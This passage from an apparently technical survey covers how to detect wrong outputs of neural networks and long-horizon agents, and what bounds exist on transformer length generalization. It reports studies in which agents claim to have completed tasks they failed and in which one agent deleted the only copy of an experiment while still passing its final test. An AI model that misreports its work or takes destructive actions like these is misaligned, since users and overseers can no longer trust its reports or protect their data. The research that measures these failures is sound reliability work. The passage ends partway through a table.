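For some tasks, a program can detect a wrong answer by checking it against the graph, however confident the network is. On a road map, as in a maze, a short program can catch any invalid route, but not a valid route that is longer than necessary.

To prove that a route is the shortest, the network can also supply a number for each node, called a potential. Take four nodes, S, A, B and G, and the route S–A–B–G from S to G. Its length is 1 + 2 + 3 = 6. The network gives the potentials S = 0, A = 1, B = 3 and G = 6:

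| Edge | Length | Difference in potential |
|---|---|---|
| S–A | 1 | 1 |
| S–B | 4 | 3 |
| A–B | 2 | 2 |
| A–G | 6 | 5 |
| B–G | 3 | 3 |

No edge raises the potential by more than its own length. The potential rises from 0 at S to 6 at G, so every route from S to G is at least 6 long. The proposed route is exactly 6 long, so no route is shorter.

A route that is too long can't pass this test. S–A–G is a valid route of length 7. To certify it, the network would have to give G a potential of 7. Because B–G has length 3, B would need at least 4, and because A–B has length 2, A would need at least 2. But S–A has length 1, so A can be at most 1.

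The check needs one comparison per edge, however large the map. The natural potentials are the distances from the start, which Bellman–Ford computes anyway, so a network that imitates it could output them along with the route. If the potentials are slightly off, the check may reject a correct route, but they can still limit how much longer the route could be than the best one. Suppose G's potential equals the length of the route, and the difference in potential across each edge is at most 10% more than the edge's length. Dividing all the potentials by 1.1 makes them valid, and they then prove that the route is at most 10% longer than the best one.

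For shortest paths, an ordinary algorithm is almost as fast as the check, so the network isn't needed. Harder problems often lack such a convenient proof. Yehudai and colleagues also trained networks to find the size of a graph's largest clique, a group of nodes all joined to each other. If a network lists seven such nodes, a program can quickly confirm that they form a clique. But nobody knows a short proof, for graphs in general, that there is no clique of eight. If the network outputs only the number 7, the program doesn't even have a list of nodes to check.

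When a network predicts a property of a molecule, a program has no way to check the answer. In NCI1, the network predicts whether a compound is active against lung cancer cells, and a wrong yes or no doesn't contradict anything in the graph. A laboratory test can reveal the error, but chemists usually use these predictions to choose which compounds to test, so they may never test a large molecule that the network wrongly rejects.

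## Do agents show it when a task is too long for them?

An agent works through a task in many steps. At each step, a language model picks an action, such as running a command or editing a file, a program carries it out, and the model reads the result before picking the next action. Each step leaves a record, so people have more chances to notice a problem than they do when a network mislabels a molecule and gives one wrong output.

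Developers rarely disclose how long an agent's training tasks were, so outside researchers can't tell whether a new task is longer than any the agent trained on. They compare shorter tasks with longer ones instead, but even the longer tasks may be within the range of lengths used in training.

Task length is also easy to confuse with other kinds of length. *The Horizon Gap* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,547 papers, distinguishes the number of steps a task requires from the number of tokens a model can take in at once. A task of several hundred steps can fit into a small context if the software around the model keeps summarizing what has happened. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) adds that the number of steps a task requires can differ from the number an agent takes. Repeated failures can lead an agent to perform 80 operations on a task that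 requires 20, and a user watching the agent sees only the 80 operations.

### Errors that compound

As with the moves of the Tower of Hanoi, small error rates compound over a long task. If an agent gets each step right with probability p, its errors are independent and it never corrects one, it completes n steps with probability pⁿ, which is 37% for 100 steps at 99% each. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, turn this around to find the number of steps, H, at which the success rate drops to s:

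H = ln(s) / ln(p)

With s at 50%, an agent that gets each step right 99% of the time lasts 69 steps, and one that gets each step right 99.9% of the time lasts 693. An improvement of less than one percentage point, which would barely show on a test of single steps, makes the agent last ten times as long.

The formula is a poor guide to real agents because all of its assumptions can be false. Agents correct some mistakes, which makes the formula too pessimistic, but their accuracy can also fall as a task goes on, which makes it too optimistic.

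Sinha and colleagues showed the fall in accuracy with a task that needs no planning or outside knowledge. The model receives a dictionary of five-letter words, each assigned a number between −99 and 99. On every turn it gets one word, looks up the number and adds it to a running total. When the models answered directly, nearly all of them got the first turn right almost every time. But even the best, Qwen3-32B, had less than a 50% chance of getting through 15 turns without an error.

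Accuracy on individual turns also declined, probably because the growing conversation was harder to process or because the model's own earlier errors made new ones more likely. To separate these effects, Sinha and colleagues replaced the model's past answers with artificial ones that contained a chosen share of errors, then measured accuracy at turn 100. When the history had no errors, smaller models were still less accurate than at the start, so conversation length does matter. That decline almost disappeared in models with more than 200 billion parameters. But every model, including the largest, did worse as the share of errors in the history rose. The researchers call this self-conditioning. A language model learns to continue a text in the most likely way, so after many mistakes it may produce another.

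Models that reason before answering didn't have this problem. At turn 100, Qwen3 models with reasoning switched on were as accurate after a history of only wrong answers as after a history of correct ones. This may be because their reasoning traces didn't refer back to the earlier answers. Deleting older turns helped models without reasoning, but this works only if the task doesn't depend on what was deleted. Telling models to check their earlier answers was less reliable, because they made new errors while checking.

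In another test, the models got many words at once and had to return the total with at least 80% accuracy. The limit was 2,176 words for GPT-5, 432 for Claude 4 Sonnet, 384 for Grok 4 and 120 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Without written reasoning, even the largest models in the test failed at more than six words. These models are all from 2025, so the more lasting finding is probably that accuracy per step depends on earlier errors, and that reasoning can remove this dependence.

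A wrong total in these experiments looks like a right one, since both are whole numbers in the requested format. Answers in the wrong format were not the main cause of failure. Checking only the output's format would therefore miss most of the errors, as it would with the small models that added long numbers.

Self-conditioning is harder to measure on real tasks because people can disagree about whether a step was right. Sinha and colleagues read annotated failures from three agent benchmarks and looked for cases in which earlier mistakes seemed to lead to more of the same. They estimate that this happened in 20% of the failures on GAIA (questions that require tools), 33% on WebShop (online shopping) and 48% on ALFWorld (household tasks in a text-based simulation). In one WebShop example, the agent kept rewording its search and paging through irrelevant results. This kind of failure is easier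 to notice than a wrong total because the repetition is visible.

### Breaking points differ by domain

How quickly performance falls also depends on the kind of work. In *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?*, Wang, Bai and colleagues (2026) built HORIZON, a benchmark that lengthens tasks in a controlled way. They define a task's intrinsic horizon as the fewest effective actions that could complete it, so an agent's wasted steps don't count. They lengthen tasks either by inserting necessary steps, such as checking a file's permissions before changing it, or by joining several short tasks.

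The team tested GPT-5 mini and Claude 4 Sonnet in four domains and collected more than 3,100 runs. On website tasks, success collapsed when tasks were made only slightly longer. On operating-system and database tasks, it held up until tasks were extended further, then dropped sharply. The two models did about equally badly in these three domains once tasks were long enough for success to collapse.

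Tasks for a pair of simulated robot arms gave the steepest decline:

| Model | Shortest tasks | Second level | Third level | Longest tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 93% | 41% | 26% | 7% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 96% | 26% | 11% | 4% |

Independent errors can't easily explain these figures. If GPT-5 mini completed each subtask with a probability of 93%, it would take about 12 subtasks to bring success down to 41%. For Claude, the drop from 96% to 26% would take about 36. The tasks involved moving three cubes, so they can hardly have been that long at the second level. The drop may be so steep partly because the model had to write its whole plan before the arms moved, so it got no feedback that would let it notice a problem.

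The exact percentages may be imprecise, since all eight are multiples of 1/27, which suggests nine tasks per level with three runs each. In the web and operating-system domains, the researchers also started with tasks that GPT-5 mini had solved in a trial run. Some of those successes were probably lucky, so part of the later decline would have appeared even if the tasks had not been made longer.

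Wang, Bai and colleagues classify failures by cause, not visibility, but their examples include both loud and silent ones. In one run, the agent had to find the total of a canceled order. It found the correct figure, $365.42, and said it would report this after visiting the Video Games page. It never did, and the run ended at the 60-step limit without an answer, which makes the failure obvious. In another run, the agent had to work with customer reviews, saw "126 records found" on a page of products and gave 126 as the number of reviews. That answer is wrong, but a user has no reason to doubt it. Both were web tasks, so the domain alone doesn't determine whether a failure shows.

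### After the first mistake

*Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (Rahman, Kim and colleagues, 2026) gives the most detailed account of how failing runs unfold. It covers 2,518 runs: 565 in software engineering, 1,851 in general computer use through a terminal, and 102 in bioinformatics. The agents used models such as Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-5 and DeepSeek-V3.2, and some bioinformatics runs used newer ones such as GPT-5.5. Runs averaged about 30 steps in software engineering and computer use, and about 10 in bioinformatics.

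For every run, two annotators independently looked for the first mistake, and a third settled disagreements. In software and computer use, every other step also has a label. A step counts as a mistake if it

- commits the agent to a decision or a change, as opposed to just reading something;
- is wrong given what the agent knew at the time;
- leads away from any path that could still solve the task.

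A sensible step that builds on an earlier mistake therefore counts as correct.

Of the 1,122 runs that contained a first mistake, 69.5% ended without the agent solving the task. In 38.5%, the agent's reasoning never acknowledged a problem. In 72.6%, the agent took further actions or declared the task done without correcting the mistake. All three happened together in 13.7% of the runs. When agents did notice a mistake, it was usually because the environment had returned an error message. When nothing was visibly broken, they noticed in only about one run in seven.

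These averages combine two very different domains. In software engineering, agents overlooked 76% of their first mistakes but still solved about three quarters of the tasks in which they had made one. Computer-use agents usually noticed their first mistake but solved less than a fifth of those tasks. Within each domain, agents that noticed the mistake recovered almost exactly as often as those that didn't. Rahman and colleagues attribute the difference between domains to feedback. A failing software test exposes an error even if the agent overlooks it, and a passing test confirms the repair. They call their findings on noticing and recovery "directional" because these rest on smaller samples than the rest of the study.

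An agent's most visible mistakes often come after the one that caused the failure. Invalid commands and other faulty actions make up 45% of all mistakes but only 24% of first mistakes, compared with 46% for errors of reasoning and planning. Someone watching for error messages may therefore see a rejected command but miss the false assumption the agent made several steps earlier.

Mistakes also come in clusters. In software engineering, agents get the next step wrong 3.0% of the time after a correct step and 40.4% of the time after a wrong one. In computer use, the figures are 5.3% and 58.1%.

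A simple model shows what these rates would imply on their own. Suppose that each step is either correct or wrong, that its chance of being wrong depends only on the previous step, and that the rates are the same in every run and at every point in it. Let a be the chance of a wrong step after a correct one, and b the chance of a correct step after a wrong one. For software engineering, a is 0.030 and b is 1 − 0.404 = 0.596. In the long run, the share of wrong steps is

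a / (a + b) = 0.030 / 0.626 = 4.8%

For computer use it is 0.053 / 0.472 = 11.2%. The chance of a wrong step k steps after a mistake is

w + (1 − w)(1 − a − b)ᵏ

where w is the long-run share. This gives the following chances:

| Steps after a mistake | Wrong step in software engineering | Wrong step in computer use |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 58% |
| 2 | 18% | 36% |
| 5 | 5.5% | 15% |
| 10 | 4.8% | 11% |

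In this model, a run of wrong steps lasts 1/b steps on average, which is 1.7 in software engineering and 2.4 in computer use. The agent soon returns to correct steps, but it may not have repaired the damage. For example, if an agent edits the wrong file and then sensibly tests, documents and submits the change, only one step is wrong but the task is still unsolved.

The real runs don't fully satisfy the model's assumptions. If every computer-use run had the average length of 31 steps, the model would predict at least one wrong step in about 82% of them, but the actual share is 45%. For software engineering, the figures are 60% and 46%. Part of the gap is because runs differ in length, but mistakes also seem to concentrate in certain runs, probably those on harder tasks. So one wrong step may follow another partly because the task is hard, not because the first caused the second. The experiment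 with artificial histories is better evidence of cause, though it used a much simpler task. The table's estimates are also too optimistic for runs that have already gone wrong, since an agent that has trouble with a task remains likely to make new mistakes.

### A correct last step

Rahman and colleagues call a failed run silent if its last step carries the label "correct". By this measure, 84.1% of the failed runs in software engineering and computer use were silent. (A figure caption in the same paper gives 83.5% overall, with 70.7% for software engineering and 87.6% for computer use.)

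The share of silent failures is less alarming than it looks, partly because about 43% of all failed runs contained no identifiable mistake. In these runs the failure built up gradually, and every step counts as correct, including the last, so they are silent by definition. Without them, the share of silent failures falls to roughly 78% in computer use and 41% in software engineering.

The other reason is that most steps are correct anyway. In the simple model, 89% of computer-use steps are correct, so the 88% of failed runs that end on a correct step is close to what chance would give. A user therefore learns little about whether a run succeeded from seeing that its last step was correct. The last step is somewhat more informative in software engineering, where 29% of failed runs end on a wrong step but fewer than 5% of all steps are wrong.

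A correct last step also doesn't imply that the agent claimed success, since it might have correctly reported that it couldn't finish. And the signal in this definition is a label that somebody assigned after studying the run, so an ordinary user doesn't have it.

Some runs that solve the task do harm along the way, which a check of the final result would miss. In one, the agent ran out of disk space and deleted the largest directory it could find, which held the only copy of a long-running experiment. The run still passed its final test. An audit with a language model flagged 65 unsafe actions across all the runs, and the agent acknowledged no risk in 97% of those actions. A few successful runs, between 3 and 14 depending on which of two models judged them, contained an irreversible, destructive action.

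### Claims of success

An agent usually ends with a message to its user, so that message is the easiest warning sign to get. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) measured how often the message fails to warn the user that the task has failed. The study calls a failure a false success if the agent claims to have completed the task but the state of the environment contradicts the claim. For example, an airline agent tells a customer that a refund has gone through, but the database has no record of one.

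The first data come from tau2-bench, where agents from eight model families handled simulated customer-service requests. A program compared the final database with the required one, and text patterns sorted the closing messages. In a sample of 200 failures, human readers agreed with the sorting 91.5% of the time.

| Domain | Failed runs | False success | Honest failure | Unclear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
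| Airline | 393 | 45% | 38% | 17% |
| Retail | 895 | 47% | 28% | 24% |
| Telecom | 442 | 3% | 79% | 18% |
| All | 1,730 | 36% | 44% | 20% |

In an honest failure, the agent admits it can't do something, hands the customer over to a person or stops to ask whether to proceed. Overall, these were more common than false successes, but the models differed widely. False success made up 13% of failures for GPT-5.2 and 79% for Qwen3-Max-Thinking, a reasoning model. In Qwen's false successes, the reasoning tended to explain why the action must have worked instead of checking whether it had.

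In the telecom domain, unlike the other two, the simulated customer can also inspect and change things such as phone settings, so a second party can verify what the agent says. This may be why false success almost vanished there. But Advani doesn't treat the result as proof, because there was only one such domain, it contained only 15 false successes, and it differs from airlines and shops in other ways.

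The second set of data comes from AppWorld, a benchmark in which agents write code to operate personal apps such as email, payments and music. Some agents record either "success" or "fail" in a database when they finish, so nobody has to interpret their language. Agents recorded "success" in 75.8% of the 1,879 failed runs with such a record. Flagging every run in which the agent reported failure would therefore catch only about a quarter of these failures.

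That percentage applies only to selected runs. Advani left out 3,120 runs in which the agent stopped without recording anything, which is itself a visible failure. Two of the four agent designs always recorded "success" on finishing, so Advani excluded them too. The models were also old and included GPT-4o and GPT-4 Turbo.

### Do agents admit failure more often on longer tasks?

One might expect false success to become more common as tasks get harder. In AppWorld, the opposite happened:

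| Difficulty level | Claimed success | Admitted failure |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (easiest) | 88.2% | 11.8% |
| 2 | 76.0% | 24.0% |
| 3 (hardest) | 70.1% | 29.9% |

The percentages are shares of the failed runs with a recorded status, so they don't mean that easy tasks are riskier overall. Suppose an agent fails 20% of the easiest tasks and 60% of the hardest. The agent would then falsely claim success on about 18% of the easiest tasks and 42% of the hardest. It would admit a larger share of its failures on the hardest tasks, but users would also encounter more false claims there.

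Even so, these figures show that length alone can't explain silent failure. On the easiest AppWorld tasks, runs that ended in false success averaged 23 calls to the apps, compared with 37 for those that ended in an admission of failure. A plausible explanation is that agents solve most easy tasks in which they meet an obvious obstacle, so the remaining failures are mostly ones they didn't notice. On harder tasks, they meet more obvious obstacles that they can't overcome.

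Harder AppWorld tasks probably tend to need more steps, but difficulty isn't the same as horizon. A direct test would give the same agent tasks of increasing intrinsic horizon and record at each level how often it admits failure, claims success or stops without an answer. HORIZON has suitable tasks, but it reports only success rates and causes of failure. Among these studies' results, the AppWorld table comes closest to such a test. It suggests that agents admit failure more often as tasks get harder, but still in a minority of cases.

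### Does a failing run look longer?

The length of a run might reveal that it has failed, since repeated failures add steps. Naagarajan and Streif (2026) tested this in *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* on 660 customer-service runs, most of them by small Llama models. Only 64 of the runs succeeded. Their corpus, SILENT-Bench, uses an earlier version of Advani's first benchmark.

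In the airline domain, longer runs were more likely to have failed, and transcript length separated failed runs from successful ones with an AUROC of 0.740. In the retail domain, the AUROC was 0.456, so failed runs tended to be slightly shorter. A length threshold set on airline runs would therefore not help identify failed retail runs, and could mislead.

AppWorld shows a similar reversal. False successes involved fewer calls than honest failures on the easiest tasks but more on the hardest (an average of 51 against 34). An agent can give up early, which shortens the run, or keep trying without progress, which lengthens it. To interpret a run's length, as with the length of a reasoning trace, a user would also need to know how many steps the task requires.

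Most failures in SILENT-Bench are omissions, in which the agent stops while the goal is still reachable. Naagarajan and Streif replayed 596 failed runs to find the first database change that made the goal unreachable, and found one in only 66 (11.1%). The other runs had no fatal step to notice, and the agent's final message was often polite and fluent. Some successful runs end with the same kind of message.

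### Warnings that nobody acts on

A run can contain clear evidence of failure that the agents don't use. Wang, Wen and colleagues examined 95 failed runs of multi-agent systems. A language model, Claude, read each run in full and recorded where the error entered, whether anything later contradicted it, and how the agents responded.

The error typically entered early, after about 18% of the run. In 72% of runs, an observation or message contradicted the mistaken belief before the run failed. In 88% of those, no agent acted on it. An agent or a tool flagged a problem in 31% of all runs, but none of the responses removed the error.

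In one example run, an agent in a simulated software company had to ask a colleague called Alex Turner where to find some code. It renamed its own chat account to "Alex Turner" and sent the question to somebody else. For the next 81 turns it reported that it was still waiting for a reply. A rule that flags repeated messages would have caught this failure early, but the agent never questioned whether it had asked the right person.

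The study includes only failed runs, so its results can't show how useful contradictory evidence would be as a warning. Successful runs may also contain observations that contradict something an agent believed for a while, and rejecting every run with such a conflict could discard many correct results. The annotations depend on a single model's judgment, although Wang, Wen and colleagues compared its findings with human labels where these existed.

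Their most striking example of a lost warning comes from a text search of 58 runs of one system, not from those annotations. In 26 of the runs, a content filter had blocked the main model and ended its work. This should have been a loud failure, but the surrounding software then produced a final answer that none of the agents had written, so anyone who read only that answer would have seen no sign of the crash.

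### Error messages turned into plausible reports

Language models can hide an error even more thoroughly, by turning it into content. Wu (2026), in *When Errors Become Narratives*, describes eight weeks of incidents in a personal-assistant system that ran about 40 scheduled jobs. In one of them, a logging bug saved an error page (HTTP 400, a standard code for a malformed request) in a place where the system normally kept news items. The language model that wrote the daily digest took the page as news. It produced an analysis of a "Hugging Face platform crisis", which never happened, and sent it to the user. (Hugging Face is a company that hosts AI models.)

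Wu calls this "fail-plausible" behavior and found it in 4 of 22 incidents. In other cases, the system invented a software release and instructions for repairing the user's computer. The model wrote fluent text based on the material it was given, as it normally does. The fault lay in the software that gave it an error message without marking it as one. A confidence score computed from the digest might not have helped, since the digest may have been a likely text given that material.

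The incidents went unnoticed for between 13 hours and 60 days. The system had 4,286 automated tests and hundreds of other checks, which showed no problem during most of the incidents. About 70% of the incidents were found because a person read the output and noticed something odd. People may not catch 70% of all such failures, because Wu could count only the ones that somebody eventually discovered, and chose incidents that had gone unnoticed for a time. The incidents also come from one system, and how long it had been running is not the same as the length of a task. Still, they show how a failure that was loud where it happened can be silent by the time it reaches the user.

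### Different meanings of "silent"

These studies define "silent" differently, so their percentages aren't directly comparable. Suppose an airline agent fails to change a booking that it should have been able to change, tells the customer so, and passes the case to a human. Whether this counts as a silent failure depends on the study's definition.

| Study | What makes a failure silent | Is the hand-off silent? |
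|---|---|---|
| Advani | The agent claims success, but the environment contradicts it | No, it is an honest failure |
| Naagarajan and Streif | The agent misses the goal without an error or crash | Yes |
| Rahman and colleagues | The last step of a failed run is not a mistake | Only if handing over was reasonable at that point |
| Wu | No usable error signal reaches a person | No, if the colleague gets the case and can act on it |

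This explains much of the gap between the 36% that Advani found in customer service and the 84.1% that Rahman and colleagues report. An agent that stops and correctly explains why it can't continue counts as honest under one definition and silent under the other.

By this report's definitions, whether a failure is loud or silent depends on who is watching and what they can see. The hand-off is loud for a customer, who reads that the booking hasn't changed, but silent for an engineer who monitors only crashes and error codes. A false claim of success is silent for both until the customer arrives at the airport or someone compares the agent's message with the database. Language models that judge completed runs often accept such claims too, as a later section explains.

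## Can success on small instances guarantee success on larger ones?

Most of the warning signals so far miss some errors, so it would be better to know in advance that a model won't make any. People can check small instances exhaustively, as Sato did for products of numbers up to 126. Such a check can be enough only if the class of models has a length generalization bound, which is a size N such that any model in the class that is right on all inputs up to size N is right on all inputs.

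### Two rules that agree on short strings

Suppose Rule A answers yes to every string of 0s and 1s, while Rule B answers yes unless the string contains ten or more 1s. The rules agree on all 1,023 strings of up to nine symbols (counting the empty string) and first differ on 1111111111. If Rule A is correct and a model has learned Rule B, the model will get a perfect score on any test that stops at nine symbols. Changing "ten" to "a million" would hide the difference from almost any tester, so success up to some fixed length can guarantee success on longer strings only if something limits how complicated the rules can be.

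For finite automata, the limit is the number of states. An automaton reads one symbol at a time and moves between a fixed number of states. Rule B needs 11 states, one for each count of 1s from zero to nine and one for "ten or more". *Non-Asymptotic Length Generalization* (Chen, Ma and Li, 2025) shows that N = 2c − 2 is enough for automata with at most c states, so N is 20 when c is 11. A tester who knows that both the correct rule and the model's rule need at most 11 states can therefore check all 2.1 million strings of up to 20 symbols and, if the model gets them all right, be certain that it is right on every longer string.

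A bound N exists for any class of rules in which only finitely many fit within a given size limit. For each pair of different rules within the limit, take the shortest input on which they differ. N is the length of the longest of these inputs, so any two of the rules that agree on all inputs up to length N agree on every input. But N may be impossible to compute. Chen, Ma and Li prove that a computable bound exists exactly when some algorithm can decide whether any two rules in the class are equivalent. If N is computable, the algorithm only has to compare the two rules on all inputs up to length N. Conversely, an algorithm that decides equivalence can be used to find N by discarding the equivalent pairs and searching for the shortest input on which each remaining pair differs.

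Context-free grammars are sets of rules that can describe nested structures such as brackets. A learner that always picks the simplest context-free grammar that fits its training strings will eventually find the right one, but no algorithm can calculate in advance how long those strings must be.

### A programming language for transformers

To study transformers in this way, researchers use C-RASP, a small programming language that describes what they can compute. At each position in a string, a C-RASP program can

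- check which symbol is there;
- count the positions so far that meet some condition;
- add, subtract and compare counts;
- combine conditions with "and", "or" and "not".

For example, a program can check that brackets match and are never nested more than four deep. At each position, let d be the number of opening brackets so far minus the number of closing ones. The program accepts the string if d is always between 0 and 4 and ends at 0. For (()()), d is 1, 2, 1, 2, 1, 0, so the program accepts it. For ())(, d is 1, 0, −1, 0, so the program rejects it. To check every position, the program counts the positions where d is out of range, and this count depends on the bracket counts. The program therefore has a depth of two, which corresponds to two transformer layers.

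Huang, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *A Formal Framework for Understanding Length Generalization in Transformers*, used C-RASP to predict which tasks transformers can extrapolate to longer inputs. They assume an idealized learner that is given the right answers for all inputs of up to n/2 symbols. The learner picks a transformer that reproduces all of these answers and is nearly as simple as possible, measured by features such as the number of layers, the size of the weights and the amount of attention between distant positions. If a C-RASP program can do the task, the chosen transformer will be right on all inputs of up to n symbols, as long as n is large enough.

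The tasks with a C-RASP program include deciding whether a string has more a's than b's (majority) and matching brackets. Parity, copying arbitrary strings and adding numbers of any length have no such program. For copying, the proof shows that the second half of an input can receive only about log n bits of information about the first half, while copying an arbitrary string of n bits requires all n. The successes with long addition in an earlier section don't contradict the result for addition, because those experiments used special position encodings or changed how the numbers were written.

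Huang and colleagues tested the predictions by training transformers on strings of up to 50 symbols and evaluating them on strings of 101 to 150. Of the 17 simple formal languages they tried, the models extrapolated on the 13 that have a C-RASP program and failed on the four that provably don't. Whether a C-RASP program exists therefore seems to be a good guide to whether a task is worth trying at larger sizes, but the theory gives no practical estimate of the threshold.

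### Why there is no computable bound for transformers

In *Length Generalization Bounds for Transformers*, Yang, Bergsträßer and colleagues (2026) proved that no computable bound exists for C-RASP programs, even at depth two, or for transformers with two or more layers. Some N still exists for each limit on program size, but it grows faster than any computable function of that limit.

The proof relies on Hilbert's tenth problem, which asked for an algorithm to decide whether a polynomial equation has a solution in whole numbers. Mathematicians have proved that no such algorithm exists. Yang, Bergsträßer and colleagues turn each equation into a C-RASP program that accepts only strings that encode a solution.

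The hard part is multiplication, because C-RASP can't multiply two counts. Their solution is to write the product out in blocks. For 3 × 2 = 6, the string is (with spaces added)

```
xxx zzz y ZZZ Y zzz y ZZZ Y
```

The program can compare counts to check that every block of z's or Z's is as long as the block of x's. There is one block of z's for each y, so the number of z's must equal the number of x's times the number of y's. Longer equations break down into steps like this one. The program checks each step in its own part of the string and checks that each variable has the same value throughout.

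If the equation has no solution, this program is equivalent to one that rejects every string. If N were computable, one could decide whether any given equation has a solution by running its program on all strings up to length N. That would be an algorithm for Hilbert's problem, and none exists, so N can't be computable.

N can be large even when the equation is solvable. The smallest solution of x² − 61y² = 1 with positive y has x = 1,766,319,049. Writing out x² in the format above takes more than 10¹⁸ symbols, so a model that always answered "no" would pass every shorter test.

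Chen, Ma and Li found computable bounds for C-RASP with one layer and for some programs with two. This is consistent with the theorem because their two-layer programs can't include a constant such as the 4 in the bracket example. Yang, Bergsträßer and colleagues show that this restriction makes the programs too weak to check brackets with limited nesting.

### What this means for trained models

The theorem rules out a general method that takes a limit on a model's size and returns a safe N, but it doesn't imply that any particular transformer will fail on long inputs. For an individual task, a modest N may be enough, and researchers may be able to prove it. The theorem also concerns perfect accuracy on every string, while a user may be satisfied with a very low error rate.

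Yang, Bergsträßer and colleagues note that trained transformers extrapolate only to limited lengths, for example from 50 symbols to 150 or from 40 to 500. They suggest that their results partly explain this, because a learner may need impossibly long strings to find the perfect solution. That explanation may hold for some tasks, but many of the tasks in these experiments have very short programs, so they probably aren't the hard cases the proof relies on.

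Imprecise weights are a simpler explanation. *Exact-Solution Volume and Length Generalization in Transformers* (2026) calculates the share of a one-layer transformer's possible weights, within a bounded region, that solve a task exactly on every input of length n. The share stays roughly constant for a task called FIRST, falls as 1/(n log n) for majority and as 1/n³ for INDEX, and is zero for parity. Making the inputs ten times longer therefore cuts the share for INDEX about a thousandfold. Training can easily find weights that are precise enough for short inputs but not for long ones, even though perfect weights exist. A design that removed one source of error on INDEX raised accuracy at ten times the training length from 60% to 85%.

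### Rounding makes the bound computable

The theorem applies to transformers that don't round numbers inside attention, but real computers do. A transformer that rounds everything to a fixed number of bits can count only up to some limit, so it can check, for example, whether a string has more than 1,000 a's, but not whether a string of any length has more a's than b's. For these fixed-precision transformers, Yang, Bergsträßer and colleagues found a computable bound that is exponential in the size of the model.

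In general, the bound can't be much smaller. The rule "yes if there are at least 2²⁰ a's" can be written as a very short program, but it gives the same answer as "always no" on every string of up to 1,048,575 symbols.

Testing all strings up to an exponential length would take a doubly exponential number of tests. *Length Generalization for Transformers via Compression* (Zetzsche, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) shows that if two programs of this restricted kind differ, they differ on some string with a short description, such as "a repeated 1,000 times, then b". Testing only these strings is therefore enough, and it reduces the number of tests to a single exponential. That is still too many for most purposes, but the result suggests that testers should include long, repetitive inputs, such as the number made of 40 nines that exposes a flaw in carrying.

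The same analysis may explain why transformers fail to extrapolate on parity even when a string can contain at most 50 a's. With such a limit, a C-RASP program can decide parity by listing every allowed even number, so transformers should extrapolate. Zetzsche and colleagues attribute the failure to the length of this list. A program for "more than k a's" only has to store k, which takes about log k digits, and their bound on the number of training examples is polynomial in k. With a limit of k a's, the parity program grows in proportion to k, and the bound is exponential in k. In experiments with k up to 64, transformers got at least 93.8% right on the counting task at up to three times the training length, but failed on parity at moderate k. The bound shows how many examples are enough, not how many are necessary, so it is consistent with the failures but doesn't prove their cause.

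### A bound from the model's own dimensions

These bounds depend on the size of a program, which a user may not know. Henry, Rizvi-Martel and Hahn (2026), in *Quantitative Generalization Bounds for Multi-Layer Transformers*, instead use the dimensions of the transformer itself. They compare a trained model (subscript s) with a transformer that always gives the right answer (subscript t). If the two agree on every string of up to C symbols, they agree on all strings. C is the smaller of

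C₀ = r (LₛDₛ|F|^(dₛ+1) + LₜDₜ|F|^(dₜ+1)) + 1

C₁ = the number of ways to choose |Σ| items from rLₛ + |Σ|

where L is the number of layers, D the width, d the width of each attention head, |F| the number of values that the number format can represent, |Σ| the number of different symbols, and r a constant that depends on the number format.

The proof describes the comparison as an automaton that can never return to a state it has left. Its longest chain of state changes therefore has a fixed length of at most C. If the two transformers ever disagree, some string of at most C symbols leads to the disagreement, because symbols that don't change the state can be removed.

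The numbers are far too large to use. With an 8-bit number format (256 values) and heads of width 64, C₀ is above 10¹⁵⁶. C₁ can be smaller. If r were 256, a two-layer model would have a C₁ of 131,841 for strings built from two distinct symbols and about 4 × 10²⁰ for strings built from ten. Even in the two-symbol case, nobody could test every string up to 131,841 symbols long. Henry and colleagues acknowledge that their results predict general trends, not realistic numbers for specific models.

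One of those trends is that a few long training strings can be worth more than many short ones. Suppose a model learns from m random strings of about ℓ symbols. The bound on its error rate for longer random strings is proportional to

1 / (m × a(ℓ))

where a(ℓ) is the probability of at least C successes in ℓ independent tries, each with a chance of 1/|Σ|. With two symbols and C = 20, a(20) is about one in a million and a(40) is 0.56. Doubling the length of the training strings would therefore cut the required number of examples by a factor of about 590,000. Below 20 symbols, there is no guarantee however many examples the model sees.

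In experiments with ordinary training, models trained on longer strings needed far fewer examples to succeed at five times the training length. More complicated tasks also needed longer training strings, as predicted.

This second guarantee covers only random strings. The error rate stays low at any length because most long random strings reach a point after which further symbols don't affect whether the two transformers agree. But a model could still be wrong on every long string of identical symbols, because such strings almost never come up at random.

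For sets and graphs, even a low average error on sizes not seen in training can require a very large number of training examples. Tahmasebi and Weber (2026), in *Dimension-Free Scaling Laws for Size Generalization*, found that under a common condition on the target function, error on inputs of the training size falls as a power of the number of examples, n, while error on inputs of other sizes falls only as a power of log n. If error were proportional to 1/log n, halving it would require increasing n from a million to a trillion. A stricter condition on the target function removes the gap.

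### When extra loops help and when they harm

Some looped networks lose accuracy if they run for too long, as in the maze and multi-hop experiments. In *Learning to Extrapolate in Depth with Looped Transformers*, Yang, Huang and colleagues (2026) derive upper and lower limits for one task, deciding whether a path connects each pair of nodes in a graph.

The network starts with a table that describes one step of a random walk, in which a walker either stays at a node or moves to a neighbor. Each loop triples the number of steps, so three loops cover 27 steps and six cover 729. After enough steps, the walker could be at almost any node it can reach, so the table shows which nodes are connected.

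Training adds a bias. If the loops used in training don't quite finish the job, the weights that fit best also push the output slightly toward a table in which every node is equally connected to every other. Each further loop adds to this bias, until the network reports connections that don't exist. With a decision threshold of 0.5, the network is right about every pair if the number of loops T satisfies

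T > log₃( ln(3s) / (−ln ρ) )

T < log₃( 1 + (3ᴷ − 1) × ln(1 + v/s) / ln(1 + δ/κ) )

Here v is the number of nodes, s is the size of the largest connected part of the graph, and ρ, which is between 0 and 1, is higher when the walk spreads slowly. The other quantities come from training. K is the number of loops, δ is the error that remains after them, and κ is the average number of separate parts minus one.

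In one experiment, the team trained with three loops on graphs made of eight separate four-node paths. Six loops were enough to solve a graph of two 16-node paths perfectly. With too few loops the network missed connections, and with too many it invented them. For a fully trained network of this kind, the formulas give the following guarantees:

| Test graph (32 nodes) | Loops guaranteed to work |
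|---|---|
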